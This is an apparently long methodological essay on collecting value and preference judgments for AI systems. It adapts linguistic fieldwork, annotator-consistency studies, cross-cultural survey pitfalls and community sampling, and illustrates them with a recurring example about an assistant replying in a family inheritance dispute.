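Linguists have argued for decades about whether informal judgments are good enough. Much of the published evidence about grammar consists of an author's own reaction to a sentence, perhaps checked with colleagues. Critics want linguists to work like experimental psychologists, using many participants who don't know the hypothesis, many example sentences, random ordering and statistical tests.

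Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, compared linguists' published judgments with the results of formal experiments. They drew 150 pairs of English sentences at random from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and presented them to 936 non-linguists. The results agreed with the published judgments about 95% of the time, with a range of 85% to 99% depending on the task and the statistical analysis.

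Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, tested 100 more sentence pairs from the same journal. In 89 pairs, people significantly favoured the predicted sentence both when they rated the sentences and when they had to choose one. Mahowald and colleagues do not find an error rate of 5% reassuring, because the average article in the sample contained 33 English examples and at that rate would include one or two doubtful judgments.

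One proposed check needs only five people. A researcher who is confident that one type of sentence is better than another writes five different pairs of sentences and shows each pair to a different person. If all five choose as predicted, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 75% of people would agree.

The rule needs so few people because it gives the researcher's confidence a head start. In their earlier experiment, Mahowald and colleagues found that published contrasts usually held up, so they treat a new one as if about seven people had already judged it, 5.9 in favour and 1.1 against. Five unanimous answers then give an expected level of agreement of

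$$\frac{5.9 + 5}{5.9 + 1.1 + 5} = \frac{10.9}{12} \approx 0.91$$

or 91%. To test the rule, they repeatedly drew five answers per contrast from their own data. On average, 54 of the 100 contrasts produced a unanimous result. In the full experiment, people had agreed with the prediction on those contrasts 92% of the time on average, and almost none pointed the other way.

A researcher studying values cannot use this starting assumption, because it comes from English sentences on which linguists expected agreement. Five unanimous answers are therefore weaker evidence about values than about grammar. Without the assumption, Mahowald and colleagues would need 12 unanimous people to reach the same 75%. If every level of agreement seemed equally likely beforehand, five unanimous answers would support a lower limit of only about 61%.

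The English results may also overstate how reliable published judgments are in other languages. In *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, Linzen and Oseki (2018) picked 14 published contrasts in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that they, as native speakers, found questionable, and tested them on 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers. Seven of the Hebrew contrasts and four of the Japanese ones failed to replicate, while all eight uncontroversial contrasts included for comparison held up. These failure rates are not comparable with the 5% for English, because Linzen and Oseki deliberately chose doubtful cases. They explain the failures by noting that when few linguists speak a language, few colleagues or reviewers can spot a bad judgment, which is worrying for small languages. Subtle contrasts also need more participants. With answers from only 20 of the Hebrew speakers,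 just four of the 14 Hebrew contrasts replicated.

Matthewson replies that linguists often cannot recruit a large sample, and that a large experiment is not always more accurate. In Akan, a language of Ghana, researchers used experimental methods that had worked for European languages and got results that conflicted with small-scale fieldwork. They suspected that the conflict arose from variable spelling, participants' use of several languages and their unfamiliarity with the test procedure. The fieldwork results fit findings from other languages, which makes them more plausible but doesn't prove them right.

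### An elder in a family dispute

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant should contradict an elder in a family dispute, and shows an annotator a message from a woman called Mara. Her uncle says her late father left his field to her brother alone, but Mara has a paper signed by her father that gives each child half. She asks whether her uncle is right. Reply A is "No. The paper gives each child half." Reply B is "Your uncle knows the family's history. You could ask him to look at the paper with you."

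When the annotator picks B, the developer can't tell why. She may believe that nobody should contradict an elder, that a machine shouldn't, or that doing so is wrong only when other people are listening. Or she may just find A curt.

A field linguist would start by specifying the situation. With the main consultant's help, she writes the story in the local language and draws it. In the story, Mara is sitting with her uncle and some neighbours after the funeral when he makes his claim. Mara reads the paper to the assistant on her phone and asks whether he is right, and everybody hears reply A. A consultant, Ana, judges the reply by choosing one of three cards: "acceptable", "wrong", or "acceptable but could be better". The linguist asks Ana why she chose that card, then tells the story again with the same reply but changes who says it or who hears it.

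| Who gives reply A | Who hears it | Ana's card | Ana's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Mara, her uncle and the neighbours | Wrong | It shamed him in front of people. |
| The assistant | Mara alone | Acceptable | She has to know where she stands. |
| Mara | Her uncle and the neighbours | Wrong | A niece doesn't correct him in company. |
| The uncle's older sister | Mara, her uncle and the neighbours | Could be better | She may correct him, but not at a funeral. |

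Ana's answer changes when only the audience changes. She doesn't seem to object to the assistant being a machine, because she judges Mara just as harshly. The older sister can say what neither Mara nor the assistant can. Ana also mentions the funeral in her last reason. The linguist had included it only as background, so she retells the assistant's version with the family gathered on an ordinary day.

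Next, the linguist asks Ana what the assistant should have said with everyone listening. Ana suggests, "The paper is here. The family could read it together when the mourning is over." The linguist adds this answer to the items she will ask other consultants to judge, and they may dislike it.

A week later, the linguist repeats the questions in a different order, with new names and a quarrel about a boat. Ana gives the same answers, except that she now thinks the assistant's private reply to the niece could be better. But this time her brother-in-law is in the room, mending a net. The linguist can't tell whether Ana has changed her mind or is being careful in front of him, so she notes who was present and asks again another day. She also saves the question of what people in the village expect for a separate session. Pasquereau also keeps different tasks apart, to avoid confusing people.

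If six consultants judged six versions of the story (the four in the table, the ordinary day and Ana's own reply) in each of two sessions, they would produce 72 judgments about one dispute. A platform could collect 72 choices between A and B much faster, but those choices would not show that the audience mattered. A developer could turn the field judgments into test questions, or into preference data in which each prompt describes who is listening. In practice, though, an assistant often doesn't know who else is in the room and may have to ask.

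### Where grammar and values differ

Ana's judgments support different conclusions from a Gitksan speaker's judgments about fry bread, though the two look much alike. Matthewson argues that even a single speaker's grammar is worth studying, because a grammar is a system in one person's mind. Speakers can be distracted or misled by a theory about their own language, as the objectors to the Seri letter were, but nobody else has better access to how a sentence sounds to them.

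Personal preferences are the value judgments most like a speaker's judgments about language. If Ana says she would rather hear the gentler reply, her neighbours can't correct her, but they can if she says that people in the village never contradict an uncle in front of others. She may be mistaken, or she may be describing only her own family. Field methods therefore suit preference data better than norm data, which need evidence from several people, and someone has to choose those people.

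Disagreement also means something different when the judgments are about values. Field linguists often suspect that disagreement comes from a badly described situation, and the Seri letter shows that they can be right. Matthewson quotes a colleague, Judith Tonhauser, who typically reports a hypothesis only if all three to five consultants agreed on every item. Applied to values, this rule would throw out the disputes that a developer most needs to know about. Pasquereau sometimes brings together people who disagree and lets them argue it out. In an argument about inheritance, the youngest person there may give way without being persuaded. It would be better to record each person's answer in private first, and to keep it even if the group later agrees.

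Listeners affect judgments about grammar too. Pasquereau once invited a new speaker to join a regular group. The others became much quieter and, when they spoke, mostly agreed with the newcomer. Pasquereau recognised the problem because the session included items the group had already judged several times. Since then, Pasquereau has tried giving each person a set of answer cards, partly to encourage independent answers. The pressure is likely to be stronger with value judgments, because people are more likely to fall out over them than over grammar. A remark about who deserves a field could reach the family the same day, and consultants should understand that risk before they agree to take part.

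The invented situations can cause harm as well. Meakins and colleagues include a comment by Al Harvey, who is of Saibai Island descent and works to preserve a language of the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. At a workshop, Harvey saw linguists illustrate an Aboriginal language with a sentence meaning "The man hit the woman", and thought it needlessly displayed a negative stereotype to a mostly non-Indigenous audience. Questions about values require harder topics than questions about grammar, so a test set could easily portray a community as quarrelsome. Consultants can help prevent this by choosing some of the situations themselves.

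AI researchers have already used parts of this routine to study values. Borah and colleagues described situations, Community Alignment asked for reasons, and PRISM let participants choose their topics. But all three worked online with 200 or more people, and none relied on repeated conversations with a few consultants.

Mahmudi and colleagues combine field elicitation with machine learning more directly, but they study word forms. In their simulation, a neural network takes the linguist's role and a database of correct forms takes the speaker's. There are five rounds of up to 400 questions each, a limit based on 20 hours of work at 100 questions an hour. The network loses one point when the speaker supplies a form, and none when the speaker only confirms a correct guess, because confirming is less tiring. Across eight languages, the researchers found it useful to spread the questions evenly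 over the possible forms and to suggest an answer when the network's confidence in it was high.

Spreading questions evenly could also help when eliciting values, for example by covering different speakers and audiences in a family dispute. Suggesting answers would be risky because a person, unlike a database of verb forms, may well agree with a suggested opinion to please whoever is asking.

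## Do the answers reflect values people hold?

A dataset records the same answer whether a respondent has believed it for years or picked it to please the interviewer. Telling these cases apart is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a question measures what the researcher intends. Wen, Amir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* that a test that works in one society may not work in another, and that researchers often neglect to check. They add that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same thing. Value judgments have no agreed correct answers to compare against, so these other measures have to come largely from the same person.

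### Four things an answer may be

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research and psychology to sort annotators' answers into four kinds. Suppose an interviewer tells a neighbour called Tomas the story of Mara and her father's field, reads him the two replies and asks which is more respectful. Tomas picks the gentler one.

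Tomas may already hold that preference. Or he may have constructed it on the spot, because he has never considered whether a phone should correct an elder and so weighs whatever the question brings to mind. In that case, he might have picked the blunt reply if the interviewer had begun with the signed paper instead of the funeral. We still learn something from his answer, since the considerations are his own. He may also have no opinion and answer only because the interviewer is waiting, which would make his answer a non-attitude. Finally, the question may have produced the answer. He may have taken "respectful" to mean "formal", or he may pick whichever reply he hears first.

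| What the answer may be | Check | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A held preference | All of the checks below | The choice stays the same and fits his other answers |
| Constructed on the spot | Reword the question without changing its content | The choice changes with the wording |
| A non-attitude | Repeat the item later, and offer "I don't know" | The choice changes for no apparent reason, or he takes the way out |
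| A product of the question | Reverse the order, and ask what the key word meant | He picks the same position again, or explains the word in an unexpected way |

The worry about non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months before. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option could change survey results substantially.

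Repeating a two-way choice once reveals little, because someone who guesses will match their earlier answer half the time. Suppose a person always repeats the choices they care about and guesses the rest. If $h$ is the share they care about, the share of repeated items that match will be

$$h + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1+h}{2}$$

A match rate of 80% would then mean that the person guessed on 40% of the items. Someone who always picks the first reply would match every time unless the interviewer reversed the order of the replies.

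Tomas could also pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the interviewer meant. If he always takes "respectful" to mean "formal", he will make the same choice every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and rewording can't detect this, so somebody has to ask him what he thought the word meant.

For routine projects, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person, so each person would judge roughly 190 to 400 items. That is reasonable for a crowdworker but too many for an elder who tires after an hour. A field linguist with a few dozen items can repeat most of them, as Pasquereau does.

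### Unstable answers in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these checks to two datasets. Few other datasets would have allowed them, because annotators seldom rate the same item twice. One was PRISM, with its slider scores for chatbot answers. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they chose mostly borderline prompts.

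The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 out of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they count, and a much wider selection in their appendix gives 55%.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real view that had not yet settled. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, then 50, then 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

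These shares describe only answers that had already proved unstable, so they don't mean that 57% of preference data are non-attitudes. The coders also relied on the prompt's topic to classify the answers. If they thought a greeting gave nobody a reason for a preference, they attributed an unstable score to a non-attitude, whereas they usually attributed unstable scores on moral questions to construction. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. PRISM participants scored opening answers side by side, so the same dull greeting may have scored 10 next to a charming one and 100 next to a broken one.

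PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, but it had three pairs that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for the pair about Goldman Sachs and 24% for a pair about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues note that judging such a prompt takes technical knowledge that annotators may lack. People might have the same difficulty with prompts about unfamiliar situations, such as someone in a fishing village rating a prompt about workplace harassment policy or a city crowdworker rating one about sharing a catch.

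The researchers then tested whether inconsistency affected the overall verdict. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their ratings picked at random}}$$

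A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. To imitate a small project, the researchers also repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50.

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their summary that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix suggests smaller effects. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, votes from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and votes from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 of 150 prompts, or about 18.6%, but removing the less consistent half would flip only the first 17, or about 11%. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two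 halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Borderline prompts also flip easily, and PluriHarms contains many of them. An effect of this size still matters when a label decides what a model refuses to discuss.

### Would filtering remove minority views?

A consistency filter compares each person's answers with their own other answers. If Tomas is the only person in the village who prefers the blunt reply, and he prefers it every time, the filter keeps him, whereas a filter based on agreement with other annotators would drop him. In PluriHarms, inconsistency had little to do with age, race, education, politics or religion, so filtering probably would not have removed many more people from one of those groups than from another. This is reassuring about filtering Americans who answer surveys in English, but not about filtering people who are new to the whole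 procedure.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it treats all variation within a theme as a sign of doubtful answers. For example, one person might give 90 to every prompt that mentions self-injury, while another gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods. The second person has drawn a sensible distinction but gets the worse ratio on that theme. Since the less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings, removing them makes the dataset stricter. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have sincerely thought that fewer prompts were harmful.

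A similar doubt applies to four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which one version was supposed to be more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, a person rated the supposedly milder version more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes. One person gave 0 to a plain question about objects people use for self-injury, and 45 to a version in which the writer claimed to want to avoid the risks. That person may not have been paying attention, or may distrust people who volunteer an excuse. A single researcher decided which version was worse, and the paper acknowledges that unusual values could explain such ratings.

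Li and colleagues analysed the same ratings and found that people who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation on their own and 7% when the researchers allowed traits to combine, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The effect of personal traits is small, but random answers would not have produced it. Both papers can be right, since a person can have a real tendency to see harm and still give erratic scores to particular prompts.

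Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out unstable answers produces a better reward model, and admit that it may discard valid ones. They also suggest giving unstable answers less weight instead of deleting them. In a small community, it would be even better to ask consultants why they contradicted themselves, because they can usually explain.

### Questions that failed in the field

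Researchers who take questions from one society to another have often found problems with the questions themselves. *Social scientists' methods don't always translate well between cultures* (ASU News, 2018) describes how Daniel Hruschka of Arizona State University and his colleagues studied whether people in rural Bangladesh give up more for those they feel close to, a tendency called social discounting. In the usual task, participants imagine a list of 100 people, from their closest friend to a distant acquaintance, and decide how much they would sacrifice for the person at a given position.

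The instructions confused people in Bangladesh. The team tried showing closeness with overlapping circles, overlapping stick figures and a row of baskets running from left to right, but none of these worked. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* points out that the original task assumed left to right is a natural way to show more or less of something. Participants understood once the baskets led away from them in a line, with nearer baskets standing for closer people. The team took four field seasons to develop the final task, in which participants sorted photographs of adults from their own village into the baskets and then decided how much rice they would give up for particular neighbours.

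A study of handwashing in Sierra Leone ran into similar trouble, even though the researchers had piloted their rating scale. For *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Luetke Lanfer, Reifegerste and Kargbo (2021) interviewed 233 people, most of whom could not read, in four villages. About half the questions asked for a rating. The researchers had tried two pictures of a scale and chosen a flight of stairs, which had improved answers in the pilot.

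Most participants still found the ratings difficult. Some used the stairs for a few questions and then just answered yes or no. Others pointed only to the top or bottom, or alternated between the fourth and fifth steps. Some seemed to point at random while giving a spoken explanation that contradicted their choice. Numbers also caused problems, and one white-haired woman gave her age as 12. Questions containing a negative confused participants most.

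The same study shows how a consistency check can go wrong for practical reasons. The researchers gave people numbered cards to match their answers from before and after the programme. Six months later, 28 of 291 people had lost their cards and 76 had brought back the wrong one. Even after comparing personal details, the researchers could not match 45 people. If a project mixed up its consultants like this, it would compare one person's values with another's and record the difference as instability. The researchers suggest letting people choose a picture or symbol they will remember, though a linguist who knows all six consultants by name wouldn't need this.

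Wen and colleagues give examples from research with children, where a question that doesn't work can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. In one test of inventiveness, children have to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to retrieve a reward. About half of Western children manage this by age seven or eight, but in a group of BaYaka children in Congo aged four to twelve, only 2% did. Outside the test, the researchers saw the BaYaka children turning pipe cleaners into jewellery, decorations and toys.

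In another test, an experimenter secretly marks a child's face and watches whether the child removes the mark after seeing it in a mirror. *Navigating cross-cultural research* reports a study in which only two of 82 children did so. Wen and colleagues report that most children in Kenya froze in front of the mirror. Local adults told the researchers that the children knew the experimenter had put the mark there and didn't want to disobey by removing it. The test was meant to measure self-recognition but partly measured respect for adults. A crowdworker who thinks that a company wrote the "right" answer may show the company similar respect.

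### A failed question or a real difference?

But the question isn't to blame for every surprising answer. Even after Hruschka's team had a task that people in Bangladesh understood, closeness made no difference to how much they gave. In *Generalizability is not optional* (2019), Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, including Hruschka, investigated whether this reflected a real difference.

The participants were 200 people in Bangladesh, 44 in Indonesia and 40 American students. They named the 20 people they felt closest to outside their household and ranked them. For five of these people, they then made six choices between keeping an amount for themselves and giving an amount to the other person. They made each choice behind a screen, dropping the ticket they preferred into a lottery bucket and the other into a bucket marked as trash. One ticket was drawn from the lottery bucket and paid out,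 with stakes of up to a day's wage.

The American students gave less to people lower on their lists. In the statistical model, their score on the study's measure of generosity falls from 0.71 for the closest person to about 0.41 for the twentieth, if both are unrelated to the participant and needier. The Indonesian score falls only from 0.67 to about 0.64, and the Bangladeshi score stays at 0.15. The researchers then looked for faults in the method that might explain the missing effect.

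| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The new task hid the effect | Give it to American students | The usual effect appeared |
| People misunderstood "close" | Compare the rankings with another measure of closeness and with kinship | Both matched the rankings in all three places |
| The choices didn't measure generosity | Look for something else that predicts giving | People in all three places gave more to the needy |
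| Too few people took part | Calculate the smallest effect the study would probably detect | About a fifth of the American effect in Bangladesh and two-fifths in Indonesia |

None of these faults explained the result. Most of the Bangladeshi participants (160 of 200) gave nothing to anyone, but closeness still had no effect when the researchers left them out.

Participants' explanations of their choices supported the finding. In all three places, most people mentioned need. Most Americans also mentioned relationships, but only 45% of Indonesians and 15% of Bangladeshis did. In informal interviews, people in Bangladesh said that giving to someone who isn't in need looks like a claim to be superior, and others frown on it. Without the interviews, a researcher might have concluded from the numbers that these villagers don't value their friends.

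Tiokhin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how all their changes to the task affected the answers, and they reject the conclusion that people in Bangladesh are not generous. Their checks make it much more likely that the difference they found is real, but a check on American students can't prove that the task works equally well in a Bangladeshi village.

The study is also relevant to filtering out inconsistent participants. Participants were supposed to switch from keeping to giving only once as the amount they could keep fell. Researchers often exclude people who switch back and forth, which here would have removed 80% of the participants who gave anything in Bangladesh and all of them in Indonesia. Yet the inconsistent participants in Bangladesh responded to closeness in much the same way as the consistent ones. The researchers considered whether people were treating the six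 choices as contributions to a running total, in which case someone who had just given rice to a neighbour might reasonably keep the next lot. In a mixed dataset, excluding everyone who switches back and forth could remove most of a small community, as can dropping annotators who disagree with the majority.

### Who asks, and who is listening

People also adjust their answers to the person asking. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this with 450 men in Bangalore, India. In one experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of them the same video on two identical phones and mentioned that one phone used a new player she was working on. Of these men, 103 preferred hers, 41 preferred the other, and 56 said the two looked the same.

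The effect was strongest when a foreign interviewer, working through a translator, questioned auto rickshaw drivers. They preferred her video by 35 to 7, compared with 19 to 9 when a local woman asked. That difference could have been due to chance, so the second experiment is more convincing. In it, the researchers made one video obviously worse. When the interviewer had no connection with either video, four of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the local interviewer said it was hers, 18 did. When the foreign interviewer said it was hers, 27 of 50 did, which is more than chose the good one.

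Someone comparing two chatbot answers should not know which one the interviewer or sponsor prefers. This is hard to ensure, because a visitor who has travelled a long way to test "our new model" has already revealed a preference.

Besides courtesy, the interviewer's ethnicity can affect answers. In *Who's Asking?*, Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016) analysed surveys in 14 African countries and found that people answered differently depending on whether the interviewer shared their ethnicity. The differences were largest where the two groups had a history of political competition and conflict. Answers given to someone from the same group aren't necessarily the true ones, since people may exaggerate their group loyalty when speaking to an insider as well as hide it from an outsider.

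Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers who were strangers, because they didn't trust the strangers' motives. Hiring an interviewer from the village may help with questions about farming, but people may find it harder to trust a neighbour with a question about a family quarrel. A project with enough interviewers can assign insiders and outsiders at random and compare the answers. With six consultants, it can at least record who asked each question and have a different person repeat the most sensitive ones.

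There is less evidence about bystanders. In Bangalore, the foreign interviewer always brought the local woman to translate when she spoke to drivers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra person from the effect of the foreigner. Laboratory experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes go along with a group's answer even when it is plainly wrong. Pasquereau's consultants grew quieter when a newcomer joined them. None of this shows how much a listening brother-in-law changes an answer about inheritance. To measure that, an interviewer could ask the same person the same questions alone and in company, varying which came first.

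### Yes or no, stairs, stories and explanations

Some of these problems depend on the form of the answer. Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to understand. *Measuring feasibility* (de Boer, Kalbarczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which Southeast Asian and Salvadoran participants preferred them to choosing a point on a scale. Mexican women in another study preferred to answer yes or no and also describe their experience at length.

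The weakness of this format is that a polite person can say yes to everything. To detect this, an interviewer can ask at one point whether a reply is acceptable and at another whether it is wrong. A person who says yes to both is probably being agreeable. The second question should use a word like "wrong" rather than "not acceptable", because negatives caused so much trouble in Sierra Leone.

Rating scales record how strongly people feel only if the steps mean something to them. De Boer and colleagues planned to use English rating scales in Bangladesh to ask whether a nutrition programme was feasible. Their translators found that "implementable" and "doable" became the same word in Bangla, as did "fitting" and "suitable", and that Bangla had no equivalent for "welcoming" a programme. The team abandoned the scales before using them, so they never learned how badly the scales would have performed.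 JiVitA, a research organisation in north-western Bangladesh, had a more promising approach. Its interviewers first ask whether a person agrees or disagrees, then how much, with an example for each step.

That approach would suit preference data well. The interviewer could ask which reply is better, and then whether it is much better or only slightly better. If the second question confused people, the project would still have a usable answer to the first.

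Stories make it easier to criticise, because the listener can find fault with a character rather than the person asking. Dell and colleagues mention a researcher who used dramatic storylines to encourage people to criticise a product. But a story can be too unfamiliar to the listener. De Boer and colleagues recall that people struggled to say whether they would pay for a food supplement they had never used, and that it was unclear how their answers related to what they would do. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have the same trouble with a story about one, so it would help to let them try it first. Another option is to ask about a real event, such as the last time a niece corrected her uncle. A study of patients in Indonesia, who held back criticism of their health centres when government workers interviewed them, also suggested asking about events and behaviour rather than opinions.

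Open explanations take longest. Luetke Lanfer and colleagues had the impression that people were more at ease with open questions and gave more meaningful answers, but they didn't test this by asking the same thing in both forms. Turning the explanations into data also brings in another person's judgment. Tiokhin and colleagues sorted participants' reasons into 13 categories. Five researchers did this separately for every statement, then settled disagreements by discussion.

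That much work is feasible for a few hundred judgments, and it can correct answers that would be wrong if taken from a scale alone. If a woman points to the lowest step while warmly explaining why the reply is good, the interviewer should ask again before writing down a 1.

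## Who can speak for a community?

Before choosing people to question, a researcher has to decide who belongs to the community. If the test is language, the size of the group can vary greatly, because "speakers" can mean people who can hold a conversation in the language or people whose mother tongue it is. Statistics Canada's 2021 census counted 825 people who could hold a conversation in Kwak'wala, a language of British Columbia, but only 255 who had it as their mother tongue.

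In some communities, most members don't speak their community's language at all. The First Peoples' Cultural Council's *B.C. First Nations Languages Report Shows Increase in Language Learners* (2023) counts 3,370 speakers, 6,985 semi-speakers and 17,103 learners among 140,195 First Nations people in British Columbia, which has 34 First Nations languages. At least 80% of these people belonged to none of the three groups.

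Whether to include that 80% depends on what the data are for. A developer testing how an assistant replies in one of these languages has reason to ask only its speakers, since they are the likely users. But people who present a dataset as describing the norms of a First Nation need a good reason to leave out most of its members, who could answer in English.

Where someone lives doesn't determine whether they can speak for a community either. In *Types of Communities and Speakers in Language Revitalization*, Flores Farfán and Olko define a community by its members' relationships and partly shared identity and goals, wherever they live. About 15,000 speakers of Yucatec Maya live around San Francisco. Most of the Lemko, a people from the Carpathian Mountains, have lived elsewhere since the Polish state forcibly resettled them in 1947. Emigrants may keep the language but come to disagree with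 relatives who stayed about what a daughter owes her parents.

Some people hide their membership in a community or disagree about what it means. After the massacres of 1932 in El Salvador, speakers of Pipil commonly denied knowing the language to stay alive. In the Polish town of Wilamowice, which has its own Germanic language, some residents now describe themselves as Vilamovian and Polish, some as Vilamovian and Austrian, and some as just Vilamovian. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (Hirmer, Leonard et al., 2021) recommends working out what counts as membership openly with the people concerned. A project may still have to choose between competing definitions, and anyone using the data needs to know which one it chose.

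### Kinds of speaker

Linguists who work on endangered languages have classified speakers by how well they know the language and how they learned it. The best-known types come from *Speakers and documentation of endangered languages* (Grinevald, 2003), which draws on thirty years of fieldwork in Latin America and on earlier work by Nancy Dorian. Flores Farfán and Olko add people who understand the language but don't speak it. *New speakers of minority languages* (O'Rourke, Pujolar and Ramallo, 2015) describes people who learned the language outside the home.

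| Type | Knowledge of the language |
|---|---|
| Old fluent speaker | Speaks the traditional form, and may speak no other language |
| Young fluent speaker | Is bilingual, and speaks with changes that older people accept |
| Semi-speaker | Is stronger in another language, and makes changes that older people reject |
| Terminal speaker | Knows only some words or phrases |
| Rememberer | Once knew the language better but has lost much of it |
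| Receptive speaker | Understands the language but doesn't speak it |
| New speaker | Had little or no exposure at home, and learned through school, a revival project or adult study |

The labels aren't standard. Meakins and colleagues use "rememberer" for someone who heard their parents speak the language but never became fluent, which is closer to the table's receptive speaker. "Terminal" refers to the supposed death of the language. Flores Farfán and Olko warn that such labels can discourage people who are trying to improve, so researchers would do better to ask people what they can understand and say than to tell them which type they are.

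These types also describe only a person's language ability. A semi-speaker may have views as firm as anyone's on whether Mara should contradict her uncle. Grinevald notes that semi-speakers know how to greet people, when to give a short answer and what is funny, so they may be good judges of whether a chatbot's reply is polite. A receptive speaker can listen to the story in the local language and explain a judgment in another.

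### Why the best consultant may be a poor sample

Linguists studying grammar need consultants who can notice small differences between sentences and talk about them. Grinevald estimates that only a few per cent of people in any community have this talent. Consultants also need free time and the patience for hours of odd questions. Choosing people this way makes sense for grammar, but the people chosen are unusual, and their values may be unusual too.

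Age is the most obvious difference. In 2018, 52% of fluent speakers in British Columbia were 65 or older, while 78.1% of learners were under 25, according to the First Peoples' Cultural Council's *New First Nations Languages Report*. A later news article, *Taking back identity*, puts the share of fluent speakers aged 65 or older at 62%. A project that recruited only the most fluent speakers could easily mistake the older generation's opinion of family duties for the whole community's.

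The people who first approach a visiting linguist are often semi-speakers. Some linguists call them "foreigner seekers". They tend to be bilingual, relatively well educated and worried about losing the language, and they may overstate their fluency. Grinevald still considers them essential, because they know the community and can lead a linguist to good storytellers. But they may not mention fluent speakers whom their neighbours look down on, or may not know that these people speak the language.

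Consultants can also face hostility for working with an outsider. Grinevald reports that neighbours often accuse them of selling the language or giving away secrets, and sometimes shun them. Consultants who keep working with outsiders anyway may care less than their neighbours about public disapproval. This hardly affects their judgments about verb forms, but it could affect their answers about whether a niece should shame her uncle.

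Highly proficient speakers may have strong views about the language itself. Flores Farfán and Olko describe some scholars, writers and activists who speak Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, and avoid words borrowed from Spanish. Teachers and other people of high status sometimes correct neighbours who use such words. A purist comparing two chatbot replies may reject the one with a Spanish word even though it gives the advice that most people would prefer.

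A consultant like Ana can still help write the story, find misleading words and explain what the answers mean, but the project also needs other people's answers.

### Lists, quotas and introductions

Random household sampling shows most clearly how common a view is. The researcher lists every household, picks some at random, then lists the adults in each and picks one at random. If a household is picked, an adult who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while an adult who lives with five others has a one in six chance. To correct for this, the researcher weights each answer by the number of adults in the household.

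Getting a list of community members is usually the hard part. *A practical guide to cross-cultural and multi-sited data collection* (Spake, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of religion and family life that surveyed nearly 6,000 people in five countries. In four of them, the team worked with health research sites that keep records of everyone living in an area, which made it easier to select and recruit participants. Few small language communities have such records, but in a village of 200 people, a few residents could probably write the list in an afternoon.

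Even a good list can produce a poor sample if the interviewer talks to the wrong person. Hirmer and colleagues report that among the Buganda and Busoga in Uganda, the male head of a household may properly answer for his wife and children. An interviewer who accepts this will collect the opinions of husbands. Families may also conceal a relative with a disability, and a list of local households leaves out emigrants. Small random samples can also miss small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the community, a random draw of 12 people will include none of its members about 28% of the time.

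A purposive sample avoids that last problem because the researcher deliberately includes particular kinds of people. For the story about Mara's inheritance, these might include nieces and uncles, people with and without land, and people who have moved away. *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age* (Radiya-Dixit, 2024) gives the example of IndicVoices, a speech dataset covering 22 Indian languages that includes people of different ages, genders and professions. Its makers collected some recordings by telephone so that people without smartphones could take part.

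A purposive sample can't show how common a view is in the community. If a researcher recruits six old people who all disapprove of a reply and six young people who all approve, the approval rate is 50% only because the researcher chose equal numbers of each. The researcher also has to know in advance which differences matter, and may never think to ask whether someone's family belongs to the village's smaller church. Where there is a list of community members, drawing names at random within each group combines the strengths of purposive and random sampling.

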